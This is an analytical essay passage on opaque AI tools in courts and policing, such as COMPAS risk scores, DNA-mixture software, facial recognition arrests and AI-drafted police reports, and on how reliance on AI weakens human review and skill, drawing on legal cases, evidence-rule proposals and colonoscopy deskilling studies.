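In 2013, police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge then received a report with his scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* reports that COMPAS uses 137 questions, such as whether the defendant's parents ever went to prison and how many friends take illegal drugs, to produce scores from 1 to 10. According to midpage's summary of *State v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis scored high, and the judge cited the scores among other factors in refusing probation. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison.

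Loomis argued on appeal that he could not challenge the scientific validity of a score whose formula the company kept secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in July 2016. It reasoned that he could check the answers and the criminal record that went into the score, and that the judge had independent reasons for the sentence. Checking those inputs would have let Loomis show that the report listed an arrest that never happened, but not that the formula gave arrests too much weight.

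The court did set limits, allowing COMPAS at sentencing "by circumscribing its use", as quoted in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*. A judge may consider a score alongside other evidence, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Any report containing a score must also carry five warnings: the company's secrecy prevents anyone from seeing how it weighs the answers; the scores describe groups and cannot identify which individual will reoffend; studies have questioned whether they overrate the risk of minority defendants; nobody had validated them on Wisconsin's population; and the developers had not designed them for sentencing.

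A judge who reads these warnings learns that the score may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction, so it is hard to know what to do differently. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS had been a problem in the case, and her colleagues had refused to let the company file a brief.

### What the secret formula was worth

In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested whether COMPAS predicted rearrest better than people with no training. They recruited 400 participants online and showed each one short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, with facts such as age, sex, current charge and previous convictions. The participants predicted whether each defendant would be arrested again within two years. They were right 62 percent of the time on average, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. The majority answer of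 the 20 people who judged each defendant was right 67 percent of the time.

They also built a formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions, and it too was right about 67 percent of the time. The company replied that its risk score used only six inputs and that most of the 137 questions served other purposes. If so, the similar accuracy is less surprising, but the secret formula is also much closer to being short enough for a court to print on one page. Cynthia Rudin's team reached similar accuracy on the same records with a few readable rules about age, sex and criminal history.

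Defendants could not test their COMPAS scores, and this opacity brought the courts no measurable gain in accuracy. COMPAS therefore does not fit the second premise of the paradox, that greater capability requires accepting some opacity.

*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, but found that algorithms predicted better than people in three other sets of records. The gap was widest when participants were not told after each answer whether they had been right, and judges seldom get such feedback. These results are a good reason to prefer statistical prediction to intuition, but they don't support keeping the method secret, because a two-fact formula also makes statistical predictions.

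Outsiders could run these tests because journalists at ProPublica had obtained COMPAS scores for thousands of people in Broward County and matched them with later arrests. As *Algorithmic fairness* recounts, ProPublica found in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated higher risk. The company answered that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both statements can be true, as in this invented example:

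| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Arrested again within two years | 500 | 300 |
| Rated high risk and arrested again | 300 | 180 |
| Rated high risk and not arrested again | 200 | 120 |
| Share of high-risk ratings that proved right | 60% | 60% |
| Share of people not arrested again who had a high-risk rating | **40%** | **17%** |

If $p$ is the share of a group arrested again, $v$ the share of high-risk ratings that prove right and $s$ the share of reoffenders rated high risk, the last row is

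$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot s$$

When $p$ differs between groups, an imperfect tool with the same $v$ and $s$ for each group must have different rates in the last row. Publishing the source code would not change this, and a legislature has to choose which kind of equality it wants.

The table also counts arrests, which are a poor measure of crime. If police arrest members of Group A more readily for the same conduct, $p$ is too high for that group, and a tool that repeats the bias will look accurate when researchers compare its scores with arrest records.

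### What judges did with risk scores

According to *Judging Risk*, Virginia was the first state to build risk assessment into its sentencing guidelines so that judges could keep low-risk drug and property offenders out of prison. The scores were advisory. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges responded to them, but found no detectable improvement in public safety or the incarceration rate. The tool mostly changed who went to prison, because sentences became longer for people with higher scores and shorter for those with lower scores.

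One reason was age. Young people reoffend more often, which raises their scores, but judges regularly gave them lighter sentences anyway. In a 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac connect this leniency with the long-standing view that young people are less to blame for their crimes. A judge who departs from the score for this reason may fully accept its prediction. They also found that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

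Kentucky, which Stevenson and Doleac (2018) also examine, required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Bail decisions changed markedly at first, but judges drifted back towards their old habits. In both states, judges remained able to work without the tool. Their independence limits the harm from a bad score, but it also limits the benefit of a good one, and it does not protect a defendant whose own judge trusts the score.

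### DNA mixtures and the fight over source code

When several people have handled a gun, a swab from its grip contains a mixture of their DNA, and some of the genetic markers may be too faint to read reliably. DNA-mixture software considers many combinations of people who could have left the mixture and calculates a likelihood ratio:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{DNA results} \mid \text{the suspect contributed})}{P(\text{DNA results} \mid \text{an unknown person contributed instead})}$$

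A ratio of 10,000 means that the results are 10,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if they did not. It does not mean that the suspect is 10,000 times more likely to be guilty than innocent. If a million other people were each as likely as the suspect to have touched the gun, then without other evidence the odds are still about 100 to 1 that somebody else did.

In *State v. Pickett*, New Jersey prosecutors used a program called TrueAllele to link Corey Pickett to a gun and a ski mask that police recovered after a fatal shooting. His lawyers asked for the source code. The vendor, Cybergenetics, offered to let their expert read it under supervision and take handwritten notes, on terms that included \$1 million in liability if the code leaked. The company's founder estimated that reading the roughly 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years, and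 he cited this as a reason why reading the code was a poor way to test the program.

Cybergenetics preferred validation studies to disclosing its code. Laboratories can mix the DNA of known people, run the software and count how often it identifies the contributors correctly, all without seeing the code. The same argument justifies prescribing lithium, whose mechanism is not fully understood. However, validation studies support the software's use only on the kinds of mixture that laboratories have tested. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology considered the evidence adequate only for mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least a fifth of the DNA. That year two programs reached different conclusions about the same suspect in a New York murder case, and the judge excluded the result that favoured the prosecution.

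Reading code can also expose faults that validation missed. After a federal judge ordered New York City's laboratory to disclose the code of its own program, a defence expert found an undisclosed step that discarded some of the data. Errors in another program, STRmix, had affected 60 cases in Australia. The New Jersey appeals court considered such examples in February 2021 when it ordered prosecutors to give Pickett's lawyers the TrueAllele code and related documents. A protective order kept the code confidential, so the defence could test it without revealing it to competitors.

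### Facial recognition and wrongful arrests

Facial recognition software turns a face into a list of numbers and looks for the most similar lists in a database of photographs. A larger database contains more lookalikes. Suppose one stranger in a million resembles the person in a security video closely enough for the software to flag a match. A search of 10 million photographs will then return about ten innocent people, whether or not the culprit is in the database. Better software might reduce this to one, but that person would probably look more like the culprit than the other nine.

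A witness is a poor check on facial recognition software. After a carjacking, Detroit police ran gas-station video through the software and put an old photograph of Porcha Woodruff in a lineup, where the victim picked her out. Woodruff was eight months pregnant and spent ten hours in jail, according to Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025). The software had selected her because she looked like the woman in the video, so the victim's choice added much less evidence than it seemed to. A judge dismissed her lawsuit in August 2025 because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025).

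Other arrests involved even less checking. In August 2024, Florida police arrested Robert Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home, in a city he had never visited. The ACLU of Florida's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* counts him among 15 people known to have suffered such an arrest in the United States. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* recounts how US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was babysitting four children. She is suing Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for \$10 million. Her complaint alleges that police treated the facial recognition match as probable cause without corroborating it (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*).

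Fifteen is a minimum, because someone who pleads guilty to a lesser charge may never learn that the case began with a face match. Nobody can calculate an error rate from it without knowing how many searches police run and how many lead to arrests.

Courts have started to require more. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss Alain Vizcay Osorio's suit against a detective over a cheque-fraud arrest. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) adds that, according to the complaint, the detective's department allowed face recognition matches only as leads. A written policy evidently offers little protection if a detective can ignore it without the judge who signs the warrant finding out. Detroit went further in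 a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested, by barring officers from building a lineup on a face match alone.

Disclosure rules vary. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court relied partly on *Pickett* in ruling that a defendant was entitled to details of the facial recognition system and how police had used it. A bill in the state would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. In a Cleveland murder case, a judge threw out evidence after police obtained a search warrant without mentioning that the software had also identified people other than the suspect, and prosecutors appealed (Biometric Update, *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*). Police can easily hand over a list of the other candidates, which gives a defence lawyer somewhere to start even if nobody can explain how the software ranks faces.

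### Police reports that AI drafts

A police report often determines whether prosecutors bring charges, and officers use it to refresh their memories before testifying. Draft One, which the police-equipment company Axon launched in 2024, produces a first draft of the report from body-camera audio. The officer fills in missing details, edits the text and signs it. Axon designed the product not to keep that first draft. An Axon manager said the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors, according to a 2025 investigation by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

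Suppose an AI-drafted police report states that a man reached for his waistband, and the video is too dark to show whether he did. The software may have made this up from an ambiguous remark, or the officer may have added it. If the agency has kept only the final text, a defence lawyer cannot tell where the claim came from. The officer can blame the software for any sentence that proves false, and may by then sincerely remember events as the report describes them. If the agency has also kept the software's draft, the lawyer can compare it with the recording and the signed report and ask the officer about each change.

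Some errors in AI-generated police reports are easy to spot. During a test in Heber City, Utah, a film was playing in the background, and the report said an officer had turned into a frog. An invented gesture or a misheard "no" is much more dangerous because it would look normal in a police report.

California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, addresses the missing drafts. Police agencies must state on a report that AI helped write it, and the officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed it. Agencies must also keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report, along with a record of who used the software and which recordings it drew on. The law preserves the evidence people need to hold an officer responsible for the words, but it doesn't make the model less opaque, and a public defender with hundreds of clients will not have time to compare every draft.

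### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

Federal courts require expert witnesses to show that their methods, including any AI they use, are reliable. But in an article presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents a non-expert witness, such as a police officer, from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

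Proposed Rule 707 would apply the reliability test for expert testimony to machine output that a party presents without an expert witness. It was open to public comment from August 2025 to February 2026. Furman (2026) records in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that some commentators saw no problem yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association thought that courts were already admitting such evidence, especially in criminal cases. Most commentators considered the term "machine-generated" too broad.

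The committee declined to advance the rule on 7 May 2026 and revised it instead. The new draft, which covers only AI, would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and would require notice to the other side. Under a draft note, courts should usually find that a system nobody can explain has not been shown to be reliable, but an expert could overcome this by describing its training and presenting validation studies that show a low error rate in circumstances similar enough to the case.

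Judge Richard Sullivan, a committee member, had made much the same distinction. In Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*, he observes that the lack of a witness who can explain how a machine learns prevents the usual courtroom test of expert methods, but "doesn't mean it's not reliable". Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI. That rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. The committee doubts that hearsay law fits, because its remedy is to cross-examine the person who made the statement.

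Rule 707 is still a proposal. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* estimated in May 2026 that no version could take effect for more than three years. In June, the senior rules committee sent the rule back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The advisory committee scheduled an October symposium on whether courts need the rule. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

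Even if Rule 707 took effect, it would apply to few of the cases above. The draft covers evidence at trial, and the federal rules of evidence mostly do not govern arrest warrants, bail or sentencing. A federal defendant in Lipps's position would still go to jail before any judge applied the rule. State courts, which handle the great majority of prosecutions, have their own rules.

### The case for the tools

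People make these decisions badly too. In a 1981 study, 208 federal judges read the same 16 imaginary cases and all agreed on prison in only three. Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to more than 60 percent of the American convictions later overturned because of DNA tests. Itiel Dror and Greg Hampikian (2011) gave 17 analysts a DNA mixture from a real rape case in which the original laboratory had concluded that a suspect could have contributed. Only one analyst agreed, while twelve excluded him and four found the evidence inconclusive.

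*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) estimated that an algorithm could have let New York City jail about 42 percent fewer defendants before trial without increasing missed court appearances. Because jailed defendants have no chance to miss court, the study used differences in how often judges release people to estimate what those defendants would have done. The estimate comes from a simulation in which judges followed the algorithm, but judges in Virginia and Kentucky often did not follow the risk scores they were given.

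The evidence of human inconsistency supports using a tool, but not necessarily a secret one. A published formula is as consistent as COMPAS, and a defendant can dispute its weights. When a tool is wrong, every courthouse that uses it makes the same mistake, as happens with employers that share a hiring model. The comparison between face recognition and witnesses is weaker still, because police usually show a face match to a witness, which combines the faults of both.

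### Giving up each tool

Courts and police could stop using most of these tools without much difficulty.

| Tool | What they would return to | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| Secret risk scores | Judges' own assessments, or a published formula | Little accuracy if they adopt a formula |
| Facial recognition | Tips, witnesses, fingerprints and other footage | Leads in cases where police have only a picture |
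| AI-drafted reports | Reports that officers write themselves | Probably little time |
| DNA-mixture software | Analysts' judgement, or no result | Evidence from complex mixtures, including evidence that clears people |

Many American courts already use the Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool with nine factors and published weights, so a state that abandoned secret scores could use it instead. San Francisco banned police use of facial recognition in 2019. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, told police in 2024 that they would not accept reports drafted with AI. An experiment in Manchester, New Hampshire, found that the AI tool Draft One did not make report writing faster, so officers there would have lost little by giving it up.

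DNA-mixture software is the only tool here that courts come close to depending on, because people cannot do its work well by hand. If courts banned it, laboratories would have to report many complex mixtures as inconclusive, and some innocent defendants would lose their best evidence. But courts could keep the method without the secrecy, since the source code for programs such as EuroForMix is public. A laboratory that switched would have to validate the new program on its own equipment and retrain its analysts, and might have to rerun old cases in which the two programs could give different results.

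## How reliance weakens human skill and review

The third premise of the paradox is that reliance reduces the skills, staff and records that people need to check an AI system or replace it. A doctor who works with AI may check its answers poorly because they sway her judgement. She may also become worse at her job, which becomes apparent only when she works without the AI. Experiments have repeatedly demonstrated this poor checking, but the evidence that experts lose their skill is more limited and partly contradictory.

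### Bainbridge's impossible task

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) mainly covers chemical plants and similar industries. An operator there who takes over from the computer needs more skill than routine control demands, because the process is already behaving abnormally. If he is out of practice, he may overcorrect and then can't easily tell whether a bad reading comes from the fault or from his own overcorrection.

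Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Those who controlled a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone answering a sudden alarm has to act without that preparation. The monitors of Bainbridge's day had once done the job by hand and were "riding on their skills", and she worried that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

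Monitoring is no easier. People can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Keeping a log does not help much, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more basic problem is that operators must monitor a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because they can ask only whether the computer's decisions look acceptable, using judgement that was already found inadequate.

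She suggested that where a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and work at a speed that the person can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. An opaque model cannot meet that condition. Her remedy for fading skill, regular practice at the controls or on a simulator, is still available.

### Automation bias

In a 1999 experiment on automation bias by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students performed a simulated flight task in which they had to respond to events shown on gauges. Some also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. The gauges were always right, but the aid occasionally made mistakes. When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. When the gauges contradicted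 the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid about two-thirds of the time.

Trained professionals make the same mistakes. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms while seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
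|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The office in the earlier worked example assumed that reviewers catch half of a system's errors, but even the most experienced radiologists in this study caught fewer. The figures probably exaggerate the problem in real clinics, because the researchers invented the suggestions and made far more of them wrong than a working product would, and no patient depended on the answers.

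A missing alert can mislead people as much as a false one. A small study tested ten British breast-screening readers on cancers that an AI had missed. They found a median of 71 percent of these cancers when reading alone, but 39 percent when reading with the AI.

Warning people does not seem to be enough. In a recent randomised trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. Those physicians reasoned less accurately than the ones who received unaltered suggestions. The course did not make the physicians immune to the errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

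Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. This suggests a simple protection, which is to have people record their own answer before they see anyone else's, as Sankt Göran's radiologists already do. But it requires a full human reading, so a hospital that wants AI to save more of its radiologists' time will be tempted to drop the practice.

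### The Polish colonoscopy study

Hiding the AI's answer can immediately remove automation bias, but deskilling, the loss of the ability to do a task unaided, would remain. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for deskilling at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI draws a box on the screen around anything suspicious.

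After the software arrived, the centres switched it on or off depending on the date, so the same endoscopists still did some procedures unaided. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided procedures from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after its arrival. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged about 28 years of experience.

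The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before the change (28.4 percent) and in 145 of 648 patients after it (22.4 percent). The rate fell by six percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The average number of advanced adenomas per procedure hardly changed, which suggests that the growths they missed were mostly less dangerous ones, though the numbers are small.

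A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of everything else that changed in those months. Data from similar centres without AI would have shown how much detection changed there over the same winter. If detection had fallen by four points at those centres, AI would explain only two points of the six-point fall in the study.

The later patients were also slightly younger, which should have lowered detection, but more of them were men, who have more adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31 percent lower. But they could adjust only for what the centres had recorded, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients. The Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long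 the endoscopists spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search for growths. She also finds it unclear whether the later patients who had unaided procedures were selected purely by chance.

Even if AI caused the whole decline, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. People with 28 years of practice are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like within three months. They may have searched less thoroughly because they were used to waiting for the AI to mark polyps. Zhou mentions an eye-tracking study in which people looked over less of the screen when AI was on. If this habit explains the decline, it might reverse quickly.

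AI can improve adenoma detection overall even if endoscopists become worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by about eight percentage points. If a centre gains eight points with the AI on and loses six with it off, its overall detection rate rises as long as it uses the AI in more than about 43 percent of procedures. But Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some endoscopists in the trials' comparison groups may already have become worse at unaided work, in which case the eight points overstate the gain.

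### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) reports a trial designed to test for lasting effects. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Before the trial, six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven between 100 and 1,000. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

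| | Before AI | With AI | After the clinics removed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced endoscopists find polyps while it was on. Their detection rate looks higher afterwards than at the start, but their later patients were also older and more often had symptoms. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start. They found no significant change among the experienced endoscopists.

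The trial is reassuring, but it does not rule out a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced group, the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall from 28 to about 23 percent. Three of the less experienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The trial also had no comparison group that never used AI. By the last phase, the less experienced endoscopists had been in the trial for an average of two years, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss. The experienced group found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill.

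The two studies can both be right. The Polish endoscopists still used AI on some days and worked unaided on others, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may fade once the AI is gone. They also cite a three-year study in which unaided detection did not fall after AI arrived, though other kinds of learning during that time could have made up for a loss. Even a temporary decline would matter in a sudden outage, when doctors would be out of the habit of searching for themselves.

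### A model of skill loss

Colonoscopy studies cover months or a few years. To project further, Park and colleagues built a mathematical model in which $H$ is human skill, from 0 to 1, and $D$ is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. Skill changes according to

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta H D$$

The first part is learning, at rate $\alpha$. It depends on $1-D$ because people learn only from tasks they do themselves, and on $H$ because they build on what they already know. Learning slows as they approach full skill. The small number $\varepsilon$ lets someone with no skill start learning again. The second part is forgetting, which happens at rate $\beta$ and increases with delegation.

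Suppose $D$ stays fixed and $\varepsilon$ is small enough to ignore. Skill stops changing when learning equals forgetting, so $\alpha(1-H)(1-D) = \beta D$, and therefore

$$H = 1 - \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{D}{1-D}$$

If this value is negative, skill falls to zero. The result depends heavily on the ratio $\beta/\alpha$, as the table shows for ratios of 0.2 and 0.6. The paper's main simulations use 0.6.

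| Share of tasks delegated | Steady skill if β/α = 0.2 | Steady skill if β/α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.53 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 83% or more | 0 | 0 |

With the lower ratio, people lose a fifth of their skill when they delegate the first half of the work. They lose three times as much when they delegate another 30 percent, because they have little practice left and each further task they delegate removes a larger share of it.

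The full model combines this with the earlier equation for delegation, in which $K$ is the AI's capability. Delegation can then lower skill, which makes the AI look better by comparison and leads people to delegate still more. Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 steps at different levels of $K$. Average skill ended above 0.8 when $K$ was below 0.8, at 0.59 when $K$ was 0.85, and at 0.16 when $K$ was 0.9. They place the threshold near $K = 0.85$, where skill falls most steeply as $K$ rises.

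Required practice limits the spiral by capping delegation. At $K = 0.9$, reserving 20 percent of tasks for unaided work raised final skill from 0.159 to 0.305. Park and colleagues describe this as preserving 92 percent more capability, which means an increase of 92 percent over 0.159, not that 92 percent of capability was kept. Final skill was still well below 0.5, the level they treat as resilient, and the simulated society reached that level only when it reserved 40 percent of tasks.

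### What the model can support

Park and colleagues' estimates of the forgetting rate for students, endoscopists, drivers and pilots should not guide policy yet, because each was calculated from only one measured decline. A formula with one adjustable number will always fit a single data point exactly, so the fit is no evidence that the formula is right.

The data points are also weak. The one for endoscopists is the Polish result, whose cause is uncertain, and the Norwegian trial would imply a rate near zero. For pilots, a 38 percent failure rate on a test is taken as a 38 percent loss of skill. The students who had practised mathematics with GPT-4 later scored 17 percent lower without it than classmates who had never had it, which shows that they learned less, not that they forgot what they knew.

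A larger test fitted the model to mathematics scores from PISA, an international school assessment, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The fit is close, but internet access is a poor measure of how much mathematics pupils delegate. Many other things also changed over those years. The average for developed countries fell by 11 points between 2003 and 2018 and by another 17 by 2022, after the pandemic had closed schools. Taken at face value, the fitted rates imply that any country where more than about 76 percent of people are online will eventually lose nearly all of its mathematical skill.

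Park and colleagues measure $K$ by dividing AI scores on four tests of knowledge, programming, medicine and law by human scores. GPT-4's ratio was 0.86 in March 2023, just past the threshold. But exam scores don't show how much of a job an AI can do, as Epoch AI found when it gave leading models its own staff's work. Revising one disputed bar exam result would also be enough to put GPT-4 back below the threshold. The threshold itself depends on people's initial skill and how much they delegate at first. In the simulations, people began with skill of about 0.8 and delegated a tenth of their tasks. According to the equations, people who begin with full skill and delegate nothing stay that way at any $K$ below 1, unless random disturbances move them from that state.

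A more basic problem with the claim that lost skill is practically irreversible is that the recovery time appears to be miscalculated. The paper calculates that people who start from zero skill and stop using AI would need about 2,000 time steps to regain half of full skill, but solving the equation with the same values gives about 92. The larger figure seems to assume that learning stays as slow as it is at the start, although the equation makes learning speed up as skill returns. Full delegation also takes about 92 steps to reduce skill from 0.8 to 0.05 at the simulations' forgetting rate. In the model, then, people can recover a skill roughly as fast as they lost it, provided that they stop delegating and somebody can still teach them.

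Park and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis. The most useful part of the model is the pattern in the first column of the table. If practice maintains skill, an institution can delegate a good deal of work and lose little skill at first, but the last tasks people still do unaided preserve much more skill than the first ones it delegated.

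### Laws that rely on a human reviewer

Lawmakers often respond to opaque systems by requiring a person to oversee them. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does this for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include many of those used in hiring, credit and policing. Providers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can

- understand its capacities and limits well enough to notice when it malfunctions
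- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

For some systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the Act allows exceptions for police and border authorities. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

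None of this applies yet. The Act's rules for most high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before then. High-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Article 14. A separate duty to support staff's AI literacy already applies.

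In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. He argued that requiring review therefore gives a false sense of security and makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools. When something goes wrong, the reviewer gets the blame instead of the officials who bought the tool or the company that built it. Green would reverse the burden of proof, so that an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show by experiment that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the decision.

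The evidence on automation bias supports the first part of his argument. Under Article 14, reviewers are supposed to be aware of the bias, but physicians with 20 hours of training still followed bad advice. Opacity makes matters worse, as Barot (2024) explains in *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters*, written for the French data protection authority's research lab. A reviewer would usually have to repeat the calculation behind a system's risk score to propose a better one. Barot also describes a 1999 study in which people tended to ignore reliable sales forecasts or make them worse by adjusting them. A reviewer who cannot judge an output may err by distrusting it as well as by accepting it.

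The claim that human review legitimises bad tools is harder to test, but some cases fit it well. In *Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted a secret risk score partly because a judge had weighed it with other evidence. UnitedHealth defends nH Predict as only a guide, despite its managers' targets for following it. In both cases, a person's involvement was used to defend a tool that nobody outside the company could test.

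Reviewers can still be useful despite Green's argument, because they can notice facts that the system never had, such as that an arrest did not happen or that a parser misread a job. Barot cites research in which people got better at deciding when to rely on a system after practising on examples of its successes and failures. The AI Act also sets requirements for accuracy, testing and risk management, so it does not depend on reviewers alone. But neither Article 14 nor the duty to appoint competent people expressly requires anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch or to check whether they could still do the job unaided. An employer could check that a reviewer was competent when she started and never check again, which is how the oversight paradox arises.

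### Harmless losses, AI that teaches and required practice

Some skills can be lost without much harm, as few people can now work out a square root by hand and little has gone wrong. *The generative paradox* (Trifonov and Levit, 2026) bases the distinction on whether people develop the ability that matters by doing the delegated work. Handing over transcription or routine calculation may do no harm, while handing over the strategy of a proof or the diagnosis of a fault may remove the practice that produces experts. Help that is harmless to someone who knows a task can also damage someone who has yet to learn it.

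People might also use the time they save for something more valuable. Park and colleagues tested this with two skills and found that total skill rose slightly when people moved their effort from the delegated skill to the other one. The benefit disappeared once AI could do both. But total skill matters less to the paradox than whether people lost the skill they needed to check the system. A radiologist who stops reading scans and becomes excellent at talking to patients has gained a useful skill, but it doesn't help her notice that the software has started to miss tumours.

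AI can also build skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish endoscopists trained with AI with three trained without it. In their first 1,000 unaided procedures after training, those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients, compared with 30.3 percent for the others. They also searched for about a minute longer, perhaps because they had learned from the frequent alerts to look carefully. But with only three people in each group, individual differences between the endoscopists could easily explain the gap.

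The design of the tool seems to matter more than whether learners use AI at all. In the study that gave students GPT-4 for mathematics, most of the harm disappeared with a version that offered teacher-designed hints instead of answers. Trifonov and Levit also cite an AI physics tutor that produced large gains, and a study in which programmers who learned an unfamiliar software library with AI help understood it less well afterwards. But hospitals and law firms usually buy AI to finish work quickly, and a tool that withholds the answer until a trainee has tried is slower.

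Institutions can also require practice. Bainbridge proposed that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift. American aviation regulators have since advised, but not required, airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often during quiet parts of a flight. Practice on ordinary cases does not prepare anyone for rare failures. Simulators can help with those, but Bainbridge pointed out that they cannot simulate faults no one has thought of. She therefore recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses.

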